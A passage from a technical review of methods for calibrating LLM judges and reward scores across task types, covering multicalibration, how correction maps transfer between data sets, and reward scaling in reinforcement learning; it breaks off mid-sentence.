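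To fit the map, the researchers obtain the judge's probability for each possible verdict, either from its token probabilities or by sampling 50 reasoned answers and counting the verdicts. They convert these probabilities into z and regress the human labels on z and the features x. They tested six LLM judges on 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, which people had rated on a five-step scale, and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, the fitted model had better accuracy, calibration and log loss than the raw judges, averaged over all six. Adding features improved log loss further, but the correction without features produced the largest gains.

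The coefficients are more informative about where judges and people differ. On Chatbot Arena, judges and people differed significantly on three features. All six judges gave less credit than people did for length and for creative, engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. GPT-4.1's coefficient for length was −0.54. Ignoring ties, if people are evenly split between two answers and one is a standard deviation longer, GPT-4.1's probability for the longer answer is about σ(−0.54), or 37%. This contradicts the common view that LLM judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that earlier work on length bias compared averages for whole systems, while theirs compared individual judgements.

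The researchers began with 47 features, from word counts to an LLM's rating of fluency, all taken from the answers. None is a task type, but the code-block feature works a little like one. On BigGen Bench, four of the six judges rated answers with code blocks significantly higher than people did. Because that benchmark rates one answer at a time, the effect resembles a separate intercept for coding prompts.

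Adding a task type to the comparison version takes more care. Bridge uses the difference between the two answers' features, and both answers to a prompt have the same task type, so the difference is always zero. The task type has to multiply something else:

log-odds = a·z + a_w·(w·z) + c·d + c_w·(w·d)

Here w is 1 for writing prompts and 0 for code, and d is the difference in length. The coefficient a_w lets the effect of the judge's confidence differ between writing and code, and c_w does the same for length. In the invented data above, a = 1.25 and a_w = −0.75 reproduce the two separate temperatures. Including every product with w is equivalent to fitting a separate regression for each category. If the regression includes only some, the categories share the remaining coefficients, which are fitted on data from both. An analyst can test whether a_w is significant to decide whether a category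 needs its own map.

The researchers came close to this when they had GPT-4o-mini sort the Arena prompts into technical and non-technical ones and fitted Bridge to each half separately. On technical prompts, no feature differed significantly between judges and people. They suggest that most of the divergence arises on subjective prompts, but warn that the split also reduced the sample. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient for bold text was 0.25 on all prompts and highly significant. On the non-technical half it was still 0.24, but no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Halving the data can therefore make an almost unchanged effect lose significance, so the absence of significant differences on technical prompts is weak evidence that there are none.

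### Calibration within overlapping groups

A separate map for each category requires every prompt to belong to exactly one category. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't. It starts from a collection of groups that may overlap and asks for one predictor f that is calibrated in all of them. For every group g and every band I of stated probabilities,

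the average of Y − f, over cases in g whose f lies in I, should be close to zero

where Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, as before.

Requiring calibration within each probability band is much stricter than matching an average. An offset can leave a judge overstating its strong preferences and understating its weak ones, and multicalibration counts both errors. A separate Platt map for each category meets the same condition within that category only if the judge's errors follow the straight line that Platt scaling assumes.

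The usual algorithm corrects one patch at a time, where a patch is the set of cases in one group that currently share one score. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a basic version. A patch's value is its share of all cases times the squared gap between its score and its observed rate. The algorithm finds the patch with the largest value, replaces its score with the observed rate, and repeats until the scores in every group are close enough to the observed rates. Each step lowers the Brier score by exactly the value of the patch.

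### A story that contains a maths puzzle

A request for a detective story whose solution depends on a probability puzzle is both creative writing and mathematics. Readers will judge the prose, but a wrong answer to the puzzle may spoil the story.

Suppose a judge gives 0.80 to each of 900 comparisons, of which 400 are plain writing, 400 are plain mathematics and 100 are puzzle stories. If a sorter files the puzzle stories under writing, the writing map gives all 500 comparisons their average rate, 0.58. If it files them under mathematics, they get 0.86. The true rate for the puzzle stories is 0.70, so their estimate is either 12 points too low or 16 points too high.

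With two overlapping groups, the patching algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Step | Writing only | Mathematics only | Puzzle stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which people agree | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Judge's score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct writing at 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Correct mathematics at 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Correct mathematics at 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Correct writing at 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

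The algorithm reaches the right value for puzzle stories even though nobody defined them as a group. After the writing correction, the only mathematics prompts with a score of 0.58 were puzzle stories, so the next correction could apply to them alone.

That was partly luck. Suppose instead that the judge gives a probability of 0.70 throughout, and people agree with it on 75% of the plain prompts of each type but only 50% of the puzzle stories. The average for all writing is then (400 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.50) / 500 = 0.70, and the average for mathematics is the same. The judge is perfectly multicalibrated on both groups, but its probability is still 20 points too high for puzzle stories. Only a separate group for the overlap would reveal the error. Six task types have 15 possible pairs, most of which would contain very few prompts.

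Errors do cancel like this in real data. Fedorova and colleagues multicalibrated a predictor of whether a language model's answers were correct, using question topics as groups. For computer security questions with a stated confidence of 70–80%, the mean confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% on questions where the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% on the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four question sets compared with topics alone. Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics. These results concern correctness, not preference, but they suggest that the category of a prompt may also be a poor guide to where a scorer goes wrong.

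Mixed prompts can also be treated as belonging partly to each type. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim et al., 2025) does this for a judge of generated images. The method clusters images by appearance and learns, for each cluster, how much to trust each of several wordings of the judge's instructions. A new image gets a weight for each cluster, proportional to e^(similarity / τ), where similarity is measured between the image and the cluster. The final probability is the weighted average of the clusters' probabilities. This amounts to separate fits when τ is very small, because each image falls into one cluster, and to one shared fit when τ is very large, because all clusters get equal weight.

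In the first version of the puzzle story, similarities of 0.6 to writing and 0.4 to mathematics, with τ = 0.2, would give weights of 73% and 27%. The result is 0.73 × 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.90, or 0.64, which is closer to 0.70 than either hard label gets. But a weighted average always lies between the values for the two types. In the second version, both types have a rate of 0.75 and puzzle stories have a rate of 0.50, so any choice of weights would still give 0.75.

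### Multicalibrating an LLM judge

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), whose authors include researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Trento, applies multicalibration to LLM judges that compare two answers. The method, CallM, treats each known bias as miscalibration within a group. The paper names three biases:

- For position, the groups depend on whether a given answer appeared first or second.
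- For length, they depend on whether that answer was shorter than the other, equally long or longer.
- For model family, they depend on whether neither answer, one of them or both came from the developer of the judge.

Every comparison has a first and a second answer, so "that answer" needs a fixed meaning. For position, the researchers order the two answers alphabetically by the names of the models that wrote them.

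CallM doesn't need these labels. It converts both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. It then subtracts one embedding from the other and keeps the 4 to 32 directions with the most variation. It passes these numbers and the judge's stated probability to MCGrad, a multicalibration algorithm built on decision trees, which searches for regions where the probability is off and corrects it there. Unlike an increasing map, CallM can therefore give different probabilities to two comparisons with the same score, and it can change which answer wins.

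The main theorem bounds the error that remains in a group g that nobody has named:

error in g ≤ the largest value, over bands I, of [α·τ + P(I)·(λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and I)

The term α·τ is the algorithm's tolerance, scaled by ordinary sampling noise. λ measures the part of the judge's error that the embeddings don't reveal, and φ does the same for group membership. ψ measures how badly the algorithm's functions approximate the part of group membership that the embeddings do reveal, and χ measures the systematic error still visible in the embeddings. Because these quantities appear in products, a group can be safe if the embeddings show either who belongs to it or where the judge is wrong.

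Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred in every comparison, and the embeddings contain no information about task type. People prefer the first answer in 70% of writing comparisons, which make up a fifth of the total, and in 45% of the others. The overall rate is 50%, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated. Here λ is 0.10 and φ is 0.40, so the bound for writing is 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.20, or 20 percentage points. This equals the judge's error on writing, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

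Naming the group removes the problem. If the algorithm receives an indicator for writing as an extra input, φ and ψ both become zero and only the tolerance remains:

error in g ≤ the largest value, over bands I, of α·τ / P(g and I)

This guarantee is weaker for rare groups. For example, with a tolerance of α = 0.01, probabilities near 0.7 and a band that holds half of the group, the bound is about 2 points for a group with 20% of all comparisons and about 6.5 points for a group with 2%.

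A second theorem gives a lower bound on the change in accuracy. For example, if CallM reverses the judge's pick in 10% of comparisons and gives the new picks an average probability of 0.6, accuracy rises by at least 0.10 × (2 × 0.6 − 1), or 2 percentage points, minus an allowance for imperfect calibration. The theorem requires the judge's original picks to be among the groups.

### Results on five data sets

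The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which wrote one confidence estimate for each pair. The researchers fitted and tested the corrections on each data set using five-fold cross-validation. The data sets are PKU (safety-related prompts, with labels for the more helpful answer), a large set of Arena votes, the smaller Arena set by Frick and colleagues, the older RewardBench, and MT-Bench.

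The length columns in the table give the calibration error of the worst length group. This error is the range of a running total of outcome minus stated probability, with the group's cases sorted by score. It is normalised and given as a percentage, so it isn't comparable with ECE.

| Data set | Comparisons | Accuracy, raw judge → CallM | Log loss, raw judge | Log loss, one temperature | Log loss, CallM | Length error, raw judge | Length error, CallM | Length error, groups named |
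|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 63% → 69% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Arena votes | 53,800 | 63% → 68% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Frick and colleagues | 10,200 | 64% → 67% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86% → 93% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79% → 81% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

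A single temperature for all prompts gives much of the improvement in log loss, and most of it on the three Arena and MT-Bench sets. A single Platt map does equally well to two decimal places. CallM's additional gain is largest on RewardBench and PKU.

Naming the groups lowered the calibration error in all 14 combinations of bias and data set (PKU has no model-family groups). The improvement was largest for length and smallest for model family, where CallM had already removed most of the error on the larger sets. Position on PKU illustrates the products in the theorem. The embeddings predicted position no better than chance, yet CallM cut the error from 12.3 to 2.8, and naming the groups lowered it only to 2.6. The embeddings evidently contained information about where the judge was wrong, even though they didn't reveal which answer came first.

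*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also reports no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations, or in all 14 with named groups. On small data sets, this is weak evidence of good calibration. For example, the raw judge passes the same test on MT-Bench, where each test fold has only about 140 comparisons, even though its length error there is as large as on the Arena votes.

The researchers don't test CallM on task types. RewardBench has broad categories, including chat, safety and reasoning, and MT-Bench has eight, including writing, mathematics and coding, but the researchers don't use them as groups. Extending the method to task types raises a difficulty that the three documented biases don't. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's removes much of what the answers share, and two answers to the same prompt share a task type. The difference between two sonnets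 may therefore look much like the difference between two programs. φ would then be large for task types, and supplying the task type as a named group would probably matter more than it did for length.

Two side experiments offer indirect evidence. The first measured calibration on 1,000 groups generated automatically from embeddings of the prompts and answers. CallM had the lowest error on four of the five data sets and cut the raw judge's error by a median of about 52%. Some of these groups probably resemble task types, but nobody labelled them.

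The second is less encouraging for corrections by category. The researchers clustered whole comparisons, prompt and both answers together, and used two simpler multicalibration methods to correct the scores within each cluster. These clusters are probably the closest the study comes to task types. Log loss improved by at most 0.01 over a single Platt map on every data set, and on MT-Bench one of the two methods was slightly worse than the Platt map. CallM, which uses the differences between the two answers, improved on the same Platt map by 0.02 to 0.09. On these data, the judge's correctable errors seem to depend more on how the answers differ than on the kind of prompt. But the clusters may have matched task types poorly, since the algorithm that formed them was not designed to separate code from creative writing.

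RewardBench could be used to test whether task types carry information that the answers alone don't. It has about 3,000 comparisons in four categories, and an analyst could report the error in each category under a single Platt map, a separate Platt map per category, CallM, and CallM with the categories as named groups. Task types would carry that extra information if the separate Platt maps clearly beat the single map and adding the named groups improved CallM.

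## Whether a correction fitted on one task type works on another

Labels are easiest to get where a program can check the answers, so a team might fit one correction on mathematics and also use it for code and writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* argues against this because the same reward score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing prompt, but it offers no measurements. Afrin and Shihab measured how well corrections transfer for LLM judges that rate the correctness of single answers.

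### Eight data sets and 1,176 transfers

Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, each answered 40 questions from each of eight English data sets. Thirteen judge models saw the question and a reference answer with each answer they rated. Eight of the judges have 1 to 7 billion parameters, four have 7 to 9 billion, and the last is Claude Sonnet 4.5. All thirteen rated the Qwen answers, but only the eight smallest rated the Llama answers.

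| Data set | Task | An answer counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Its last number matches the reference |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | It picks the right option |
| SQuAD | Questions about a passage | It contains the reference phrase or shares enough words with it |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | It gives the right yes or no |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that need several steps | It gives the right yes or no |
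| HumanEval | Python functions | It passes the unit tests |
| SAMSum | Summaries of chats | Its word-overlap score is at least 0.30; a small LLM decides between 0.15 and 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Its overlap with the best answer is at least 0.40; a small LLM decides between 0.20 and 0.40 |

SAMSum has the weakest labels. The small LLM decided 65% of them, and the 0.30 threshold alone would have given the same label for only 32.5% of the answers. That LLM also appears to be the Qwen model that wrote half of the answers. Separately, the judges saw only the first 300 characters of each answer, so they may have rated some programs without reading them in full.

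A transfer consists of one judge, one source data set and one target data set. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 source answers and tested it on 24 target answers. The other 16 target answers served as a small labelled sample from the new task. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of data sets give 448 transfers for each of the two answer generators. The four larger judges add 224 and Claude adds 56, making 1,176 in total. The same questions recur in many transfers, so they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent transfers would. To account for this, Afrin and Shihab computed confidence intervals by resampling whole judges and whole data sets.

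### What an accuracy gap can reveal

An obvious warning sign is the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the shares of correct answers in the source and the target. Afrin and Shihab prove a lower bound on the calibration error of a borrowed map. If the map's mean output equals the accuracy on the source, then

calibration error on the target ≥ accuracy gap − change in the map's mean output

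Suppose a correction fitted on mathematics has a mean output of 0.70 there, which matches the 70% of answers that are correct. On code, its mean output is 0.60, but only 40% of answers are correct. Accuracy is 0.30 lower on code, while the mean output is only 0.10 lower, so the calibration error on code is at least 0.20.

The bound can be zero even when the actual error is large. In the table, a map fitted on mathematics gives every answer a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, and each task type has 80 answers. The first three rows follow the example in Afrin and Shihab's proof.

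| Task type | Correct among answers at 0.25 | Correct among answers at 0.75 | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (source) | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50% | – | 0 |
| Code | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Factual questions | 5 of 20 | 45 of 60 | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 0 |

Code and summaries have the same accuracy and the same distribution of scores, but the fitted correction works perfectly for one and moves scores in the wrong direction for the other. Factual questions have the largest gap but no calibration error, because the judge's mean score rose to match the larger share of good answers.

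To calibrate a judge on a new task, a team needs either some labels from that task or an assumption about how it relates to the old one. More unlabelled answers are not enough. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 to every answer in the new task, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. The prompts, answers and scores look identical in both cases, so any procedure without labels must output the same probability for both. An output of 0.5 is wrong by 0.25 in either case, and any other output is wrong by more than that in one of them.

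### How often borrowed maps did harm

The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score on the target test answers than the judge's raw scores. The table covers the eight smallest judges. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

| Map | Labels come from | Change in Brier score, Qwen answers | Harm rate, Qwen answers | Change in Brier score, Llama answers | Harm rate, Llama answers |
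|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | Source (24) | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Isotonic | Source (24) | −0.078 | 0.33 | −0.113 | 0.22 |
| Temperature | Source (24) | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Temperature | The seven other data sets, pooled | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
| Platt | Target (16) | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |
| Temperature | Target (16) | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |

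Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between a harm rate of 0.34 for Platt scaling on source labels and 0.09 for temperature scaling on 16 target labels. These two setups differ in both the map and the source of the labels. Switching from source to target labels lowers the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, and the interval for the 0.09 runs from 0 to 0.24. The pooled temperature gave nearly the same average gain as the one fitted on target labels, which is the best evidence in the audit for reusing a map.

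Platt scaling probably transfers worse because its shift reflects the source's accuracy, which can differ from the target's. About a fifth of the Platt maps had a slope near zero, so they gave every answer almost the same probability. If a team fits such a map on a data set where 90% of answers are correct and applies it to one where 30% are, it gives every answer a probability of 0.9, for a Brier score of 0.57. Temperature scaling can't produce this error, because the flattest map it allows gives every answer 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25.

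The raw judges averaged 0.414 on the Qwen answers, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.267 with source labels, 0.251 with pooled labels and 0.243 with target labels. Most of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the confidence of overconfident judges that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (their average AUROC was 0.61). A temperature fitted on almost any data would lower their confidence.

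Better judges have less overconfidence to remove, so a Platt map borrowed from another task type may hurt them more. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299, and a borrowed map made it worse by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the raw score was 0.232, and a borrowed map made it worse by 0.052. Platt maps fitted on 16 labels from the target task type improved the score by 0.118 for the four judges and by 0.052 for Claude, and they never did harm for Claude. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive because it includes only one frontier model. If it holds, reusing a Platt map is riskiest for the judges that developers are most likely to use now.

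### The accuracy gap as a warning

The accuracy gap was a poor predictor of these failures. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after applying a Platt map fitted on another task type was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the Llama answers, the correlation was 0.09. When the gap and the outcome were computed from the same labels, the correlation on the Qwen answers rose to 0.44, which would have made the gap look much more useful than it is.

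The gap predicts failure weakly partly because it is noisy. An accuracy estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of up to 12.5 points, and the gap is the difference between two such estimates. The true gap might predict failure better, but a team with 16 labels would face the same noise. The judge's raw Brier score on those 16 answers predicted failure more reliably. Judges with worse raw scores also had worse corrected scores, for both answer generators.

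Afrin and Shihab also turn the lower bound into a formal test, which rejects a map only if its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. The test subtracts six times a margin for sampling error from the estimated bound. With 16 labels on each side, the margin is 0.44, so the test subtracts about 2.7 and can never reject a map. With 1,266 labels on each side, the margin is 0.05 and the test still subtracts 0.30. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 0.10, and a team with that many labels could fit a new map instead. Passing the test does not show that a map is good.

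### Reweighting the source

Importance weighting tries to adapt a correction from one task (the source) to another (the target) without target labels. If long answers make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, each long source answer counts five times in the fit and each short one counts 0.56 times. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights give the same fit as labelled target data would, provided that a given case has the same probability of being correct in both tasks and the source contains every kind of case that appears in the target.

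They tested their implementation on artificial shifts built from real judge scores, where they knew the right weights. Each figure is a mean Brier score.

| Shift | Plain Platt | Platt with estimated weights | Platt with exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong change in the mix of scores, with a pattern that Platt scaling can't fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild change in the mix of scores | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
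| Same mix, but the link between score and correctness reverses | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real transfers between data sets | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

Weighting worked in the case designed for it but made no difference on the real transfers. The weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish source questions from target questions by their words, and it usually did so perfectly. No GSM8K question looks like a HumanEval problem, so the source questions all got almost equal weight. Code and creative writing would have the same problem. A representation of something the tasks share, such as answer length or the judge's reasoning, might overlap more, but Afrin and Shihab did not test one.

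Another method that uses unlabelled data assumes that only the share of correct answers changes between tasks. It improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 on artificial data with exactly that change, but on the real transfers it did worse than leaving the scores uncorrected, with a harm rate of 0.49.

### From mathematics to four other tasks

The audit has only 40 questions per data set. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used 1,024 answers for each of five tasks, from the correctness part of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The main model they tested, built by their company, FuturixAI, is a "decision model" that reads an answer and outputs a probability that it is correct. They compared it with an ordinary LLM judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. The judge's probability comes from the likelihood of each option letter. They fitted one Platt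 map per scorer on mathematics and applied it unchanged to the other tasks. The table gives the ECE before and after.

| Task | Share of answers correct | Decision model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (fitted here) | 36% | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 48% | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 50% | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
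| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39% | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 60% | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The same procedure helped the decision model on all four new tasks and hurt the ordinary judge on all four. The size of the correction may explain the difference. The decision model's map lowers 0.9 to 0.85, while the ordinary judge's map lowers it to 0.69. Mathematics, where the maps were fitted, had the lowest accuracy of the five tasks, so the larger correction probably goes too far on the others. Platt scaling had the same risk in the audit, because a fitted map depends on the accuracy on the task it was fitted on.

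Code remained the decision model's worst task. Of the 487 code answers it gave a raw probability above 0.9, only 74% were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that scores a program without running it can't detect the edge case that fails a hidden test. Refitting on 100 code labels lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, so code needed its own map even though the borrowed one had helped slightly.

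The map also became inaccurate when the difficulty of the mathematics problems changed. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the decision model's corrected probabilities as the reward for training a small policy model. On ordinary mathematics problems, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy through 100 training steps, even though the map was fitted on answers from four other models. This is some evidence against the warning in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that a map goes out of date as the policy improves, though the run was short. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the mean probability was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a similar problem for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Standard calibration methods did poorly on AIME competition problems, which were outside the data used for fitting.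 A map can therefore transfer worse between two sets of mathematics problems than between mathematics and general knowledge.

### Corrections that use more than the score

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) based the correction on the judge's internal activations rather than its score. They trained a probe, a linear regression on these activations, to predict whether the judge's choice between two answers was right. Half of the 4,000 training cases were human preferences and half were correctness questions. The table compares the probe's ECE with that of the confidence the judges stated in words, averaged over six judges.

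| Test data | Judges' accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, same source as training | 64% | 0.164 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 66% | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench (new) | 88% | 0.040 | 0.129 |

The probe transferred well to JudgeBench, which has correct and incorrect answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It did badly on the much easier RewardBench, where it was too cautious. Its predictions evidently didn't rise enough to match the higher accuracy, which is the situation where the lower bound applies. The judges' stated confidence looks good on RewardBench mainly because they are nearly always confident, and there they are usually right.

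One probe could still serve several task types if its training data included them. The probe's average ECE on the five correctness tasks in its training mixture ranged from 0.034 for mathematics to 0.061 for graduate-level science. The judges' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.086 on mathematics and 0.219 on code. Including a task type in the training data may matter more than fitting a separate calibration map for it.

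Two studies of models' confidence in their own answers, which is related to judging but easier to measure, also found that calibration can fail to transfer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a map from token probabilities to how often repeated answers agree. The map worked well on the data it was fitted on, but did worse than the raw probabilities on other mathematics data sets. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), one training method matched the best calibration on code after training on code, but lost that advantage when the model moved to the study's other domain. The best method kept its lead in both directions, so calibration isn't always lost.

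### Human ratings

None of these tests applies a map fitted on code to creative writing, and the audit uses no human annotation. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) does use human ratings. It compares 17 ways of correcting LLM judges on five data sets with scores from 1 to 5. The preferred method is quantile matching. If a judge gives 4 or less to 70% of the answers and people give 3 or less to 70%, a judge's 4 becomes a 3. The paper fits a separate map for each judge, data set and rated quality, so it does not test transfer. But the data set affected the success of the correction more than any other factor, including the method. Using a quantile map on a different data set would also be risky, because the map is built from the source raters' whole distribution of scores. A map fitted to generous raters would make the judge generous everywhere.

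*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI output on occupational tasks. It corrects the judges' scores with isotonic maps, using cross-validation grouped by task, which normally means testing each map on tasks left out of the fit. The maps removed almost all of the average error (at most 0.003 remained) but explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Maps fitted to the mean rating typically missed the share of answers that workers would accept by 10.7 points. Fitting directly to acceptance cut the pooled error to 0.1 points or less. A map can therefore fail even on the same tasks when it is used to estimate a quantity it was not fitted to.

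### What carries over to preferences

Afrin and Shihab say that pairwise preferences need a separate calibration target. Their theorems still apply if the outcome is "people prefer the first answer", because the proofs need only a yes-or-no outcome. But if every pair appears in both orders, the first answer wins exactly half of the time in every task type, so the accuracy gap is always zero and therefore useless.

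The gap between task types becomes informative again if the outcome is whether people agree with the judge's pick and the score is the judge's confidence in that pick. In the earlier example of a judge with 75% and 90% confidence levels, people agreed with it 87% of the time on code and 69% on writing, and its confidence was the same on both. A map fitted on one task type therefore has the same mean output on the other, so its average error there must be at least the 18-point gap. Using the code map on writing raises the average error from 13.5 points to 18, and using the writing map on code raises it from 4.5 to 18.

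When every pair of answers appears in both orders, Platt scaling has no shift, so preferences avoid the term that probably caused most of the damage in the audit. *WildReward* (2026) fits a Platt map to the score gap between two answers, the form a reward model would need, but it fits and tests the map on halves of the same benchmark. None of these studies tests whether a temperature fitted to preferences on code also works on writing.

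A score offset is a shift, so it may be much less safe to use on another task type. With the constant-lead estimates for the Gemma model, the offset is −2.99 for factual questions and −0.73 for mathematics. Applying the factual offset to mathematics would lower the model's implied win rate from 0.62 to 0.08, against a target of 0.446. Applying the mathematics offset to factual questions would lower it from 0.94 to 0.88, a small improvement. A correction from a task type with a smaller error in the same direction therefore helps somewhat, but if the other task type's error is much larger, the correction can be worse than none.

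*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which describes a family of decision models, reports that temperatures fitted on its own calibration data didn't always transfer to a new benchmark. It therefore replaces any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so the correction can reduce confidence but never increase it. In the example above, this would stop the code map (T = 0.80) from raising the judge's confidence from 75% to 80% on writing picks that people agree with only 63% of the time. It would not stop the writing map (T = 2.0) from lowering the judge's confidence from 75% to 63% on code picks that people agree with 80% of the time. If a team sends every comparison below 70% confidence to a human, those code picks would be reviewed unnecessarily.

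## Other ways to make a reward depend on the task type

Fitting a correction for each task type takes human labels, and a correction borrowed from another type may do harm. Developers who train one policy model on several task types also treat the types differently in ways that need few new labels, by rescaling the rewards, giving the judge different criteria for different prompts, or using a different grader for each type. These practices differ from calibration because none of them fits a score to a measured frequency, as a probability map or a score offset does.

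### Rewards on different scales

Reinforcement learning makes the policy model more likely to give answers with a higher reward than expected and less likely to give answers with a lower one. The size of the change depends on the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. In mathematics, a verifier usually compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 or 0. If the policy model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the advantage is +0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for an incorrect one.

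A reward model's scores have no fixed range. If the answers to a chat prompt score 10 or 20 equally often, their advantages are +5 and −5, so each is weighted ten times as heavily in the update as a mathematics answer with an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5. Adding a constant to every chat score wouldn't change the advantages, but they grow with the spread of the scores.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Where and What to Reward?* when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training, on mixtures of prompts. Their algorithm samples only one answer per prompt and uses a second network to predict the expected reward. In one run, half of the 5,000 prompts were competition problems scored by a verifier and half were chat prompts scored by a reward model. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20, which would shrink the chat advantages in the example above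 to ±0.25, half the size of the mathematics ones.

The first two columns of the table give the percentage of competition problems solved. The last two give win rates against versions of GPT-4, as judged by another LLM.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics only, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
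| Half each, verifier for mathematics, reward model ÷ 20 for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

The run with two kinds of reward kept the gain in mathematics and most of the gain on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues conclude that the verifier helps a little on competition problems but lowers the score on AlpacaEval. They trained the mixture with one reward model twice, with different random seeds. The benefit of the verifier is doubtful because the one of these runs missing from the table scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, about the same as the run with the verifier. The AlpacaEval loss is probably real, since it is at least 6 points and the two seeds differ by 1.5 points.

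The cause of that loss is less clear. A verifier doesn't measure conversational quality, so half of the prompts gave no direct signal about it. Dividing by 20 may also have made the chat rewards too weak, but no run used another divisor. Training on a similar mixture of general-knowledge questions and chat, with the same divisor, was unstable. A third of the way through, the model solved 46% of the problems on a coding test where other runs solved about 80%, though it later caught up.

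Training in stages avoids the scale problem because the two rewards never share a batch. The last row also had twice as much training as the others, which may account for some of its lead.

A fixed divisor corrects the average difference in scale between two sources of reward, but not differences within each source. About 24% of the chat prompts concerned technology and 13% concerned arts and entertainment. If the reward model's score gaps are twice as wide on one subject as on the other, they're still twice as wide after division. A separate divisor for each subject would correct this, unless the wider gaps reflect a real difference in how much people agree.

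### Normalising within each prompt

An algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt can set the scale prompt by prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, computes

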